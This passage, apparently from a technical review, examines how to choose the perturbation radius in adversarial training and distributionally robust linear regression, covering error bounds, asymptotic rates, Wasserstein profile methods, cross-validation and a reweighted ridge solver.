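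The condition fails if X has two identical columns, because a vector v with 1 in the entry for one column, −1 in the entry for the other and 0 elsewhere gives Xv = 0. In the wheat data, γ is probably tiny or zero because neighbouring positions in the genome are correlated. The 2023 bound doesn't need the condition, so it holds even with duplicated columns.

Under the condition, and with δ at least 2 times the noise ratio, the theorem of Xie and Huo is equivalent to

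(1/n)‖X(β̂ − β*)‖₂² ≤ 6δ²s · max{ 9(‖ε‖₁/n)²/γ², 164‖β*‖₂² }

δ now appears squared. With a radius of order √(log p / n), this gives the rate s log p / n.

The improvement comes from a better estimate of ‖d‖₁. The 2023 proof treats it as a fixed multiple of ‖β*‖₁, so the noise term is proportional to δ. Xie and Huo compare the objective at β̂ with its value at β* and distinguish two cases. If d is concentrated on the s relevant inputs, ‖d‖₁ is at most 4√s·‖d‖₂, which is at most 4√s·u/γ by the restricted eigenvalue condition. The noise term is then proportional to δ√s·u, which gives an inequality of the form u² ≤ Cδ√s·u. It follows that u ≤ Cδ√s, so u² ≤ C²δ²s. Otherwise, the comparison limits u directly to a multiple of δ‖β̂‖₁, which is at most 9δ‖β*‖₁.

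#### What minimax optimality means

Xie and Huo describe this rate as minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any estimation method can achieve, where the worst case is over all true coefficient vectors with s nonzero entries. An analyst who knew the s relevant inputs in advance could fit least squares to them alone, with an expected in-sample error of σ²s/n. The factor log p is roughly the increase in error from having to find them among p candidates. Lasso and the square-root lasso were already known to reach this rate.

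This optimality is about the rate as n, p and s vary, with the noise level and the size of the coefficients kept within fixed limits. The corresponding lasso bound with known σ is proportional to σ², but Xie and Huo's bound contains the larger of a noise term and 164‖β*‖₂². Their bound therefore stops improving if the noise becomes small and the coefficients don't.

In 2024, Ribeiro and colleagues restated the result as an error of order σ·s log p / n, the same as for lasso. The original theorem doesn't support this, and the units don't match, since squared error has units of σ². The one-input calculation above suggests that the true error may well fall with σ², but the published proof doesn't establish this.

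#### Constants and simulations

The constants are too large for practical use. To satisfy the condition with high probability, Xie and Huo set δ to about 5.7√(log p / n). With 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, this is about 1.5, three times the default. For roughly normal outcomes, the zero threshold is at most about 1.25, so every coefficient would be zero.

The error bound is useful only with far more data. At that radius, its second term alone is about 32,000 · ‖β*‖₂² · s log p / n. If the relevant inputs are uncorrelated, a model with all coefficients zero has an error of only ‖β*‖₂². Since the corollary also assumes p > n, the bound can't fall below that error with fewer than about 400,000 examples, even if s = 1.

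In their simulations, Xie and Huo used δ = 1/√n. The data had between 50 and 400 examples, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 500 inputs, of which eight were relevant, with coefficients from 0.1 to 1.05. If the inputs were standardised and uncorrelated, this radius is about a fifth of the default and an eighth of what their theorem would typically require. The prediction error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the simulations agree with the rate, but at a radius that the theorem doesn't cover.

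#### Between adversarial training and the square-root lasso

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) shows that the 1/n rate holds for a family of methods under the same restricted eigenvalue condition. In this family, the adversary may shift some examples further than others, as long as an average of the shifts stays within δ. This average is the q-th root of the mean of the q-th powers of the shifts, with q anywhere from 2 to infinity.

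At q = ∞, the average equals the largest shift, and the method is adversarial training. At q = 2, only the root-mean-square shift is limited. The adversary does the most damage by giving each example a shift proportional to its absolute residual, and the worst-case loss is then

(√((1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)²) + δ‖β‖₁)²

This is the square of the square-root lasso objective, so both have the same minimiser. The two methods with similar noise rules are therefore the two ends of one family, and the sparse rate also holds for every method between them.

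### Grouped inputs

Some inputs belong in groups. Genes often act together, and an analyst who codes a four-level category as three yes-or-no columns would normally want to keep or drop all three. Ordinary ℓ∞-adversarial training does not account for these groups because it limits the shift to each input separately.

Xie and Huo also analyse group adversarial training, which divides the inputs into L groups and limits the Euclidean length of the shift within each group. The limit for group l is δ/ωₗ, where ωₗ is a weight the analyst chooses. The dual norm is found by dividing the Euclidean length of each group's coefficients by that group's weight, then summing over the groups. Like the penalty in group lasso, it tends to set whole groups of coefficients to zero.

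The radius δ, measured in the attack norm for groups, must again be at least twice the noise ratio. The formula for the zero threshold holds for any norm, so an analyst can compute a default radius for groups by simulating ‖Xᵀε‖ / ‖ε‖₁ with the group norm in the numerator.

If g groups are relevant and contain m inputs in total, the error has order (m + g log L)/n, compared with s log p / n for the ungrouped method. The two rates agree when each group contains one input. Otherwise, grouping helps if the relevant inputs fill a few groups and hurts if they are scattered across many. The next table shows this comparison for the 500 inputs of the simulation, divided into 125 groups of four.

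| Position of the eight relevant inputs | m + g log L | s log p |
|---|---|---|
| Two full groups (as in the simulation) | 17.7 | 49.7 |
| One in each of eight groups | 70.6 | 49.7 |

These numbers leave out the constants, which differ between the two bounds, so they indicate only the direction of the effect.

In the simulation, group adversarial training had lower prediction error than ordinary adversarial training. With 400 examples, it estimated the smallest coefficient, 0.1, as 0.09, while the ordinary version estimated it as 0.06. For the largest coefficient, 1.05, the estimates were 1.03 and 1.02, respectively. A second simulation, with 600 inputs that included a four-level category, gave similar results.

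Part of this advantage may come from the choice of radius. Xie and Huo used the same constant, 1, for both methods, but the Euclidean norm of four equal coefficients is half their ℓ1 norm. The same radius therefore penalises a full group about half as much in the grouped version, and a lighter penalty should shrink the coefficients less. A fairer comparison would set each method's radius to the same multiple of its own noise ratio.

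The explicit rate also assumes that the columns within each group are uncorrelated and have the same norm. Columns that code a single categorical variable generally violate this once they are centred, so the analyst would have to transform them first.

### New inputs and other assumptions

All of these bounds treat X as fixed, so they measure how well the model recovers the noiseless outcomes for its training examples. Most users care about new examples, and the error on those can be much larger when there are more inputs than training examples. For instance, if two inputs are equal in every training example, swapping their coefficients doesn't change the in-sample error but can make predictions much worse for new examples where the inputs differ.

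For new examples from the same source, the limit on ‖β̂‖₁ helps. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix of the inputs (with mean zero), and let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n. The error on new inputs is dᵀΣd and the in-sample error is dᵀΣ̂d. They differ by at most the largest entry of Σ − Σ̂, in absolute value, times ‖d‖₁². The 2023 proof gives ‖d‖₁ ≤ 9‖β*‖₁, so the difference is at most

81‖β*‖₁² · max |Σ − Σ̂|

For independent examples with inputs bounded by M, the last factor is typically of order M²√(log p / n). The slow rate therefore also holds for new examples, with a larger constant. The same argument can't give the fast rate, because this correction shrinks more slowly than s log p / n. The argument doesn't apply if the new inputs come from a different source.

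The bound on the inputs matters little when the noise is Gaussian, because each entry of Xᵀε is exactly normal however extreme the individual inputs are. With other noise, if a few extreme inputs dominate a column of X, the corresponding entry of Xᵀε depends mostly on a few noise values, and a radius simulated from Gaussian noise may be too small.

The 2023 theorem places no conditions on ε, so β* can be any coefficient vector, with ε defined as whatever β* leaves unexplained. The theorem therefore still applies when the true relationship is curved, and it then compares β̂ with a good linear approximation. But ε then includes the curvature, which may correlate with the inputs more strongly than random noise would, and the simulation doesn't account for this.

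The same proof also appears to give the bound for ℓ2 attacks, with ‖β*‖₂ in place of ‖β*‖₁, because Hölder's inequality holds for every norm and its dual. But the noise ratio is much larger there, of order √(p/n) for standardised inputs instead of √(log p / n). The ℓ2 bound is therefore informative only when there are many more examples than inputs, or when the coefficients are small and the inputs are so strongly correlated that they vary in only a few directions.

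## How fast should the radius shrink as data accumulate?

If the number of inputs is fixed and the aim is clean accuracy, the radius should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the default radius already does. Two separate theories support this rate, one based on how the fitted coefficients behave as n grows and the other on how far the sample must move before the true coefficients fit it best.

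### Radii proportional to n^(−γ)

In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, Xie and Huo (2024) set the radius to δ = η/n^γ, where n is the sample size and η and γ are positive constants. They derived the distribution of the fitted coefficients as n goes to infinity for linear regression, logistic regression and related models with a fixed number of inputs.

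For small δ, adversarial training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is δ‖β‖₁ times the average absolute slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared error this is the familiar term 2δ‖β‖₁ times the mean absolute residual. It moves the coefficients by an amount of order n^(−γ), while random noise moves them by an amount of order 1/√n. The larger of the two determines the limit:

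- **γ above 1/2:** the noise dominates, and the coefficients have the same limiting distribution as without an adversary.
- **γ equal to 1/2:** both effects are the same size. The error shrinks like 1/√n, but the coefficients are biased.
- **γ below 1/2:** the penalty dominates. The error shrinks only like n^(−γ), and n^γ times the error approaches a fixed value.

Exact zeros come from the kink in the ℓ1 norm, as they do at the zero threshold. Moving an irrelevant coefficient away from zero improves the fit at a rate of order 1/√n and raises the penalty at a rate of order n^(−γ), so the coefficient stays at zero whenever the second rate is larger. At γ = 1/2 either rate can be larger, so the coefficient is zero with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and above 1/2 that probability goes to zero. An ℓ2 attack gives no exact zeros in the limit for any γ, because the Euclidean norm has no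 kink near a nonzero true coefficient vector.

Xie and Huo conclude that only γ = 1/2 can recover zeros, and that no γ selects exactly the right inputs with probability approaching 1. This seems wrong for γ below 1/2. If the inputs are independent, the penalty dominates in large samples, so irrelevant coefficients are exactly zero with probability approaching 1 while the relevant ones stay nonzero. The fixed value in Xie and Huo's limit is then zero for the irrelevant inputs. If the inputs are correlated, selection can still fail, because shrinking the relevant coefficients leaves signal in the residuals that can make irrelevant coefficients nonzero.

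#### What the constant does

The rate leaves η open, which matters a great deal. With independent standard normal inputs and Gaussian noise, in the limit at γ = 1/2, an irrelevant input drops out with the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than 0.80η in absolute value, and every relevant coefficient is too small by 0.80η standard errors. The noise level cancels. For ten inputs, the default radius corresponds to η ≈ 3.5.

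The next table applies this limit to ten inputs, three of them relevant. The last column gives the expected squared error of the coefficients as a multiple of σ²/n. The last row is for the two-step method described below.

| Method | Chance that all seven irrelevant coefficients are zero | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, or γ above 1/2 | 0% | 10 |
| γ = 1/2, η = 1 | 2% | 6.5 |
| Default radius (η ≈ 3.5) | 96% | 26.5 |
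| Adaptive version, γ between 1/2 and 1 | 100% | 3 |

The default radius reliably excludes irrelevant inputs, but it shrinks each relevant coefficient by 2.8 standard errors, which makes it worse than least squares here. The example is unfavourable to the default because it has few inputs and because in the limit every relevant effect counts as strong. With 1,000 inputs, three of them relevant, and many more examples than inputs, the squared error would be about 1,000 for least squares and 52 for the default.

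### Simulations

Xie and Huo tried three values of γ, all with η = 1, on data with ten independent standard normal inputs. In the linear model the relevant coefficients were 1, 0.8 and −0.4, and in the logistic model they were 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the Euclidean distance between the fitted and true coefficients.

| Radius | Linear, n = 100 | Linear, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 10,000 |
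|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/3) | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| n^(−1/2) | 0.24 | 0.050 | 0.19 | 0.032 |
| n^(−1) | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.32 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive, γ = 2/3 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.18 | 0.014 |

In the plots, γ = 1/3 gave biased coefficients, γ = 1 failed to shrink the irrelevant ones, and γ = 1/2 did reasonably well on both. In the linear model, γ = 1 had lower error than γ = 1/2 at every sample size, but in the logistic model, γ = 1/2 had the lowest error of the three from 4,000 examples upwards.

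These numbers are somewhat uncertain because Xie and Huo enlarged a single dataset instead of averaging over many. The linear errors are also too large for the stated noise variance of 0.01. With 100 examples, least squares would typically be off by about 0.03, and a radius of 0.01 should barely change that, but the reported error is 0.09. Perhaps the noise was larger than stated, or the solver stopped early.

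### The adaptive version

A single radius treats all inputs alike, so it can't penalise the irrelevant ones heavily without also shrinking the relevant ones. Xie and Huo's adaptive adversarial training gives each input its own limit, in two steps:

1. Fit the model without an adversary, and call the coefficients b.
2. Run ℓ∞-adversarial training, but let the adversary shift input j by up to δ/|bⱼ|.

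The limit on input j's shift shrinks like n^(−γ) if the input is relevant, because bⱼ settles near a nonzero value. If the input is irrelevant, bⱼ is of order 1/√n, so the limit is larger by a factor of about √n. For γ between 1/2 and 1, the penalty shrinks faster than the noise for relevant inputs and more slowly than the noise for irrelevant ones. The method then selects exactly the right inputs with probability approaching 1, and the bias of the relevant coefficients becomes negligible. Selection is also consistent for γ of 1/2 or less, but the bias remains.

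The method needs a first-step estimate that converges to the true coefficients. Least squares provides one only when there are more examples than inputs, but any other consistent estimate would also work. The theory also assumes that the true coefficients stay fixed as the number of examples grows, so it is of little use for effects about as large as their standard errors.

On the California housing data, which have eight inputs, a poor first step seems to have hurt the adaptive version when training examples were few. With 100 examples, its squared prediction error was 0.64, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for the ordinary version at the three values of γ. With 1,500 examples, it had the lowest error by a small margin, at 0.321 against 0.323 for the ordinary version with γ = 1.

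### Guarding against nearby distributions

The second theory starts from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of data distributions. In the Wasserstein version, this set is a ball around the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each of the n data points. The distance between two distributions is the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other.

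The order of the distance determines how to combine the lengths of the moves. Order 2 uses their root mean square and order ∞ uses the longest move, as in the family of methods between adversarial training and the square-root lasso. For example, with four data points and a radius of 0.1, an adversary with an order-2 ball may shift one point by 0.2 if it leaves the other three alone, while an adversary with an order-∞ ball may shift all four points by up to 0.1 each.

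The order-∞ ball therefore gives adversarial training. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves this equivalence, and also that an adversary with a finite-order ball of the same radius is more powerful. The equivalence also requires that outcomes stay unchanged, as they do in adversarial training. *Adversarial flows* (2024) enforces this with a distance that is infinite if any probability moves to a different outcome.

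For ℓ∞ shifts with outcomes fixed, the radius of the order-2 ball is the λ of the square-root lasso. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved this and used it to choose λ. (They write δ for the square of the radius, so their formula is λ = √δ.)

### The robust Wasserstein profile method

Blanchet and colleagues look for the smallest ball that contains, with 95% probability, some distribution under which the true coefficients β* are optimal. The method has five steps.

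1. State the condition for β* to be optimal. For squared error, the product of the residual y − xᵀβ* with each input must average zero.
2. Measure how far the sample is from meeting it. In a finite sample Xᵀε is not exactly zero, so the condition fails slightly. The profile function at β* is the smallest distance from the sample to a distribution that satisfies the condition.
3. Take the 95th percentile of this distance. A ball contains a suitable distribution exactly when its radius is at least the distance, so the percentile is the radius required.
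4. Replace the unknown distribution of the distance with a bound. In large samples, √n times the distance has a limiting distribution that depends on β* and σ. For Gaussian noise, Blanchet and colleagues bound it by √(π/(π−2)) ≈ 1.66 times the attack norm of Z, where Z is a normal vector with the same covariance as the inputs.
5. Simulate Z many times, take the 95th percentile of 1.66‖Z‖, and divide by √n.

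The simplest example is estimating a mean from 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1. The smallest change that gives the sample the true mean is to shift every observation by the error of the sample mean. Setting the radius to the 95th percentile of the absolute error gives about 1.96/√100 = 0.196, which is half the width of the usual 95% confidence interval.

In regression, each distribution in the ball has its own best coefficients, and together these coefficients form an approximate 95% confidence region for β*. Blanchet and colleagues show that this region also contains the robust solution. They offer this as a reason to trust the radius, but it doesn't imply that the radius minimises prediction error.

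#### How it relates to the default radius

The default radius is also a profile radius, for the case in which no input matters. If β* = 0, the residuals equal ε however the inputs move, so the adversary has to shift the inputs until Xᵀε becomes zero. If each example can move by at most δ, the shifts can change Xᵀε by any vector of size up to δ‖ε‖₁, measured in the attack norm, and by nothing larger. The smallest sufficient δ is therefore

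‖Xᵀε‖ / ‖ε‖₁

which is the noise ratio. With a limit on the root-mean-square shift, the same calculation gives ‖Xᵀε‖ / (√n‖ε‖₂), the quantity that Belloni and colleagues simulate for the square-root lasso. For a ball of order r it gives ‖Xᵀε‖ / (n^(1/r)‖ε‖ₛ), where 1/r + 1/s = 1 and the subscript s denotes the ℓs norm. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* requires a radius above twice this last expression for its error bound.

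If some inputs do matter, shifting them also changes the residuals. This gives the adversary a second way to meet the condition, so the required radius should be smaller. For ℓ2 shifts and uncorrelated standardised inputs, the exact limit that Blanchet and colleagues derive is √(1 − R²) times as large, where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the inputs explain. If the inputs explain half the variance, the radius falls by 29%.

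The factor of 1.66 goes in the opposite direction. It protects against every possible β*, but appears unnecessary when the noise is symmetric around zero. Pairing each noise value with its negative and using the convexity of the norm shows that, in the limit, no β* needs a larger radius than β* = 0. The argument also works for per-example shifts. In large samples with symmetric noise and a fixed number of inputs, the default radius should therefore have the profile property with at least 95% probability, whatever the true coefficients are.

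The table compares the rules for 442 examples and 10 uncorrelated inputs under an ℓ∞ attack. Each rule multiplies 2.80/√n, the 95th percentile of ‖Z‖∞/√n, by a constant.

| Rule | Limit applies to | Constant | Radius or λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root lasso, no safety factor | Root-mean-square shift | 1 | 0.133 |
| Square-root lasso, safety factor 1.1 | Root-mean-square shift | 1.1 | 0.147 |
| Profile method, bound for any β* | Root-mean-square shift | 1.66 | 0.22 |
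| Profile method, published formula for many inputs | Root-mean-square shift | 2.75 | 0.37 |
| Default radius | Largest shift | 1.25 | 0.167 |

The default is larger than the first value because an adversary who can concentrate the shifts on a few examples needs a smaller budget to have the same effect.

The fourth row looks like a slip. For problems with many inputs, Blanchet and colleagues recommend

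λ = π/(π−2) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/(2p)) / √n

but their theorem bounds the square of the distance by a multiple of π/(π−2), so the distance itself requires only the square root of that constant. With the formula as printed, every coefficient in this example would be zero unless some input had a correlation of at least 0.37 with the outcome.

Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 300 or 600 inputs and between 350 and 10,000 examples. The worst-case loss over the ball was meant to exceed the lowest achievable expected error 95% of the time. It did so 96% to 98% of the time, a slight overcoverage one would expect from a cautious bound.

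An analyst who wants a smaller radius can first estimate β* and insert the estimate into the exact limit, though the radius then depends on the outcomes too. Blanchet and colleagues proposed this but left the study of its benefits to future work. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) later gave an algorithm of this kind for confidence regions, which shrink like 1/√n as long as the first estimate is consistent.

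### Radii that cover the whole distribution

Older rules made the ball large enough to contain the true data distribution itself, using concentration inequalities, which bound the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. With d variables, that distance shrinks only like n^(−1/d) as the sample size n grows. For ten variables, a hundred times as much data reduces the radius by 37%, whereas a radius proportional to 1/√n falls by 90%.

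Sharper inequalities can't fix the slow rate, because the distance really is that large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes the rate as essentially optimal. It also points out that covering the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary for the worst-case loss to bound the true loss. The profile method needs to cover only the d true coefficients, while a distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom.

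For adversarial training, the older criterion fails if the outcomes are continuous. The adversary can't change the outcomes, so every distribution in the ball has exactly the n outcomes of the sample, and no radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution.

In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gao (2020) gave what he describes as the first finite-sample guarantee for general losses that avoids the slow rate. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026) proved such a guarantee for models that predict a quantile of the outcome, such as its median. Their radius shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, for every order of the Wasserstein distance, including order ∞.

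The constant is again far too large to use. It is at least 360√(d + 2), so with 30 inputs and 10,000 examples the radius exceeds 20. Zhang and colleagues searched only radii up to 2 in their experiments. For samples of 10 to 10,000 examples, they recorded the radius with the lowest test loss, the radius that cross-validation chose, and the smallest radius whose worst-case loss bounded the true loss in at least 95% of trials. All three shrank at roughly 1/√n, as the theory predicts.

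### Other recent work on choosing the radius

The 1/√n rate also appears outside regression. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (2026) studies how to estimate the inverse of a covariance matrix. For normal data, a zero in this inverse means that two variables are independent given the others. With an ℓ∞ radius of η/n^γ, the estimator again produces exact zeros at γ = 1/2, along with a bias and a non-normal limiting distribution.

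*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) used the profile method to choose a radius for investment portfolios, then scaled it up and down in simulations. With moderate radii, performance stayed fairly close to that of an investor who knew the true model, but it worsened when the radius was too large. An approximate percentile may therefore be good enough in practice.

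Simulation can also be used to set a vector of radii when a single radius is too crude. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) does this by simulating samples from candidate distributions, measuring how far each sample falls from its source, and averaging the results. The default radius also uses simulated samples, but this method measures distances between distributions, so each draw requires solving an optimisation problem instead of computing one matrix product.

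Other researchers use conformal prediction, which calibrates a model's uncertainty on held-out examples. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests it as a starting point for the radius, but warns that the resulting ball isn't guaranteed to contain the true distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains one model to predict the ball's centre and another to predict its radius, then corrects the radius by conformal calibration. The calibration was reliable in controlled experiments, but the learned radii did not consistently turn out smaller than those of simpler rules or lead to better decisions.

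## How does cross-validation choose a radius, and does it do better?

Cross-validation chooses the radius whose fitted models best predict held-out examples. It uses the outcomes, which the default radius doesn't, so it can adapt to the strength of the signal. In the benchmarks below, lasso with a cross-validated penalty predicted new examples as well as or slightly better than ℓ∞-adversarial training with the default radius. The benchmarks don't include adversarial training with a cross-validated radius.

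### The procedure

Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, set out the standard procedure for lasso, which needs few changes for the radius:

1. Compute the zero threshold, ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁, and build a grid of candidate radii from there downwards, each a fixed fraction of the one before.
2. Divide the examples at random into K parts, called folds. K is usually 5 or 10.
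3. For each fold and each candidate, train on the other folds and record the squared prediction errors on the fold left out.
4. Add up the errors for each candidate and choose the one with the smallest total.
5. Train once more on all the data with the chosen radius.

Radii above the zero threshold all give the same model, so the grid can start there. With more inputs than examples, it can stop at the interpolation threshold, because radii below that also all give the same model. If these limits differ by a factor of three, as in the earlier example with 60 examples, a grid of 20 values has steps of only 6%. With more examples than inputs, the lower end is a matter of judgement. Chetverikov and colleagues made each candidate 0.9 times the one before, which gave them about 100 values over a very wide range.

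Both thresholds change a little when a fold is held out, so it is safer to extend the grid slightly at each end. The analyst should also recompute the means and standard deviations for each set of training folds, so that the held-out examples don't influence the fit.

The chosen radius may be slightly too large for the final fit because, with five folds, each model in step 3 trains on only 80% of the examples. If the best radius is proportional to 1/√n, it is about 12% larger for those models than for the full dataset. Multiplying the chosen radius by √0.8 ≈ 0.89 before step 5 would correct for this.

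### Clean or perturbed scores

Step 3 scores the models on unaltered examples, which suits an analyst who wants clean accuracy. An analyst who expects attacks can instead score each held-out example by its worst-case error,

(|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + δₜ‖β‖∗)²

where δₜ is the threat radius, the size of perturbation that the deployed model is likely to face. The closed form makes this as cheap as clean scoring.

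Clean and perturbed scoring can select different radii. Suppose a small training radius gives a mean squared error of 0.50, a mean absolute error of 0.56 and a dual norm of 1.0, and a larger one gives 0.52, 0.58 and 0.7. Clean scoring selects the smaller radius. With δₜ = 0.2, the worst-case scores are about 0.76 and 0.70, so perturbed scoring selects the larger one.

The threat radius has to be the same for every candidate. Scoring each model at its own training radius would unfairly favor small radii, because any model's worst-case error increases with the radius.

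### The cost, and a faster solver

With 100 candidates and five folds, cross-validation requires 501 fits, while the default radius requires one. The extra fits hardly matter for datasets like the diabetes data. On the full wheat data, a single fit takes up to five minutes, so 501 fits could take more than 40 hours. Starting each fit from the previous solution would reduce that time.

Even one fit on the wheat data was impractical with CVXPY, the general-purpose solver that had not converged after a day. The faster solver that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2024 relies on an identity for squared sums. For positive numbers a₀, …, aₚ,

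(a₀ + … + aₚ)² = min over η of Σⱼ aⱼ²/ηⱼ

where the weights ηⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The minimum occurs when each weight is proportional to its aⱼ. For example, (1 + 3)² = 16, and the weights 1/4 and 3/4 give 1/0.25 + 9/0.75 = 16, while equal weights give 20.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the solver applies this identity to each example, with a₀ equal to the absolute residual |eᵢ| and the other terms equal to δ|βⱼ|. The kinks disappear, and for fixed weights the problem becomes a ridge regression,

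min over β of Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + Σⱼ γⱼβⱼ²

in which every example and every coefficient has its own weight. After each ridge regression, the solver updates the weights to

wᵢ = (|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁) / |eᵢ|

γⱼ = δ Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁) / |βⱼ|

and repeats. (The update formula printed in the paper omits the δ in front of ‖β‖₁.)

The earlier example has two data points, both with input 1, and outcomes 1 and 3. At δ = 0.2, the exact coefficient is about 1.73. Starting with all weights equal to 1, the solver's first four ridge regressions give coefficients of 1.33, 1.58, 1.68 and 1.71, which approach the exact value.

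Much of the saving on the wheat data comes from having far more inputs (p = 55,067) than examples (n = 504). Solving a ridge regression directly takes on the order of p²n + p³ operations, but an equivalent formula takes n²p + n³, which is about 12,000 times fewer here. When n and p are both large, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend the conjugate gradient method, which solves each ridge regression only approximately. An exact solution would be wasted effort because the weights are about to change.

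In their timings with 10,000 inputs, the new solver took 13 seconds, while CVXPY took 141 seconds with its default settings and 32 with the commercial solver MOSEK. With 30,000 inputs, the times were 42, 165 and 100 seconds. These differences are much smaller than the difference between five minutes and a day, so the failure on the full wheat data may be due to convergence problems in CVXPY's default solver as well as the size of the dataset.

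### Instability in small samples

A cross-validation score is an average over a finite number of examples, so it is partly random. If the prediction errors are normal, the standard error of their mean square over n examples is √(2/n) times the mean square itself. That is 18% for the 60 examples of the air pollution data, 7% for the 442 diabetes patients and 0.6% for the 54,000 diamonds. Comparisons between candidate radii are more precise, because every candidate is scored on the same examples. But the score usually changes little near its minimum, so small random differences can still change the chosen radius a lot. A different random division into folds can change it too.

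Chetverikov and colleagues measured this variation for lasso in simulations with 5,000 datasets per setting. They compared the chosen penalty with the effective noise, which is the smallest penalty that suppresses all chance correlations. With 100 examples and 40 inputs, the chosen penalty was less than a sixth of the effective noise in 7% of datasets and more than half of it in 9%. With 400 examples and 400 inputs, the choice varied much less, and in 98% of datasets it was between a third of the effective noise and the full effective noise.

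### Why cross-validation keeps too many inputs

In almost all of these simulations, cross-validation chose a penalty below the effective noise. The default radius is set to exceed the corresponding noise ratio 95% of the time, so a cross-validated radius would usually be smaller, and the model would include more irrelevant inputs.

Even at the best radius for prediction, the model keeps some irrelevant inputs, so keeping them isn't a failure of cross-validation. Suppose there are 40 independent inputs, of which four have strong effects and 36 are irrelevant, and many more examples than inputs. In the large-sample limit from the previous section, the radius with the lowest squared error is about 36% of the default. At that radius, the model keeps about nine of the irrelevant inputs. Their coefficients are small and add little error, whereas a radius large enough to remove them would shrink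 the four relevant coefficients too much. At the default radius, the squared error is about 3.5 times as large as at the best radius.

This may explain why the smaller radius that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2023 worked well on the wheat data. That test provides no evidence about the current default.

The simulations of Chetverikov and colleagues show the same trade-off for lasso. They used four relevant inputs with coefficients 1, −1, 2 and −2, correlated normal inputs and noise with a standard deviation of 1. They compared cross-validation with a formula for the penalty,

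λ = 2.2σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.1/(2p)) / √n

and gave the formula the true σ. With 100 examples and 40 inputs, it gives λ ≈ 0.67. This is almost the lasso counterpart of the default radius, since a 5% level without a safety factor would give about 0.65. The table shows the mean in-sample prediction error. (Chetverikov and colleagues label these figures as norms, but they fall about fourfold when n quadruples, as squared errors should.)

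| Examples, inputs | Cross-validation | Best single penalty | Formula | Datasets where cross-validation kept more than 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 40 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.07 | 21% |
| 100, 400 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.35 | 85% |
| 400, 40 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.29 | 17% |
| 400, 400 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 91% |

Cross-validation came close to the single penalty with the lowest average error in each setting. The formula's error was three to six times as large as cross-validation's. But cross-validation often kept more than five times as many inputs as were relevant, and quadrupling the number of examples barely helped.

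The default radius would probably do worse than the formula here. Using the earlier expression for the expected adversarial loss with normal data, we can roughly estimate its prediction error. With 100 examples and 40 inputs, the default is about 0.40 and the error about 2.7, compared with 4.5 for a model that sets every coefficient to zero. With 400 examples, the default is about 0.20 and the error about 0.56. These errors are 14 and 12 times those of cross-validated lasso.

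Heavy shrinkage works poorly in this design. Neighbouring inputs are positively correlated but have coefficients of opposite sign, so their effects partly cancel and the model needs large coefficients to capture a moderate signal. The feedback described earlier for the square-root lasso then makes the adversarial penalty even heavier.

An analyst who wants a model that uses fewer inputs can choose the largest radius whose score is within one standard error of the best. This rule is common for lasso, and it gives up some accuracy.

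### What theory guarantees

Standard proofs for lasso assume a penalty above the effective noise, so they don't cover the penalties that cross-validation usually chooses. *Prediction error of cross-validated Lasso* (2015) analysed a related procedure, with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/4) before squaring. Chetverikov and colleagues proved a faster rate for the ordinary procedure. With s nonzero coefficients and Gaussian noise, the in-sample prediction error is at most of order

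(s log p / n) · log(pn)

The first factor is the rate for a well-chosen penalty. The second accounts for not knowing that penalty, and is about 8 for a dataset the size of the diabetes data and 17 for one the size of the wheat data. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no numerical guarantee for either.

The proof has three main steps:

- **The fold models predict well.** The grid contains at least one good penalty and only about log n candidates. The candidate with the best score therefore can't be much worse than the good one.
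- **Models that predict well are sparse.** For lasso, the expected number of nonzero coefficients equals the total sensitivity of the fitted values to the noise. Chetverikov and colleagues use this to show that a lasso fit with a small prediction error can't have too many nonzero coefficients, even if its penalty is below the effective noise.
- **The final model is close to the fold models.** It minimises the lasso objective on all the data, so its predictions can't differ much from those of a weighted average of the fold models.

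Extending the result to adversarial training would take new work on at least the second step, because that step uses a formula specific to lasso. The theorem also assumes that no combination of inputs has a variance close to zero. Like the restricted eigenvalue condition, this assumption probably fails for the wheat data.

Chetverikov and colleagues also bound the number of inputs that cross-validated lasso keeps, but the bound is very loose. It exceeds s by a factor of at least (log p)² · log n · log(pn), which is more than 500 with 100 examples and 40 inputs.

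### Alternatives that avoid or extend cross-validation

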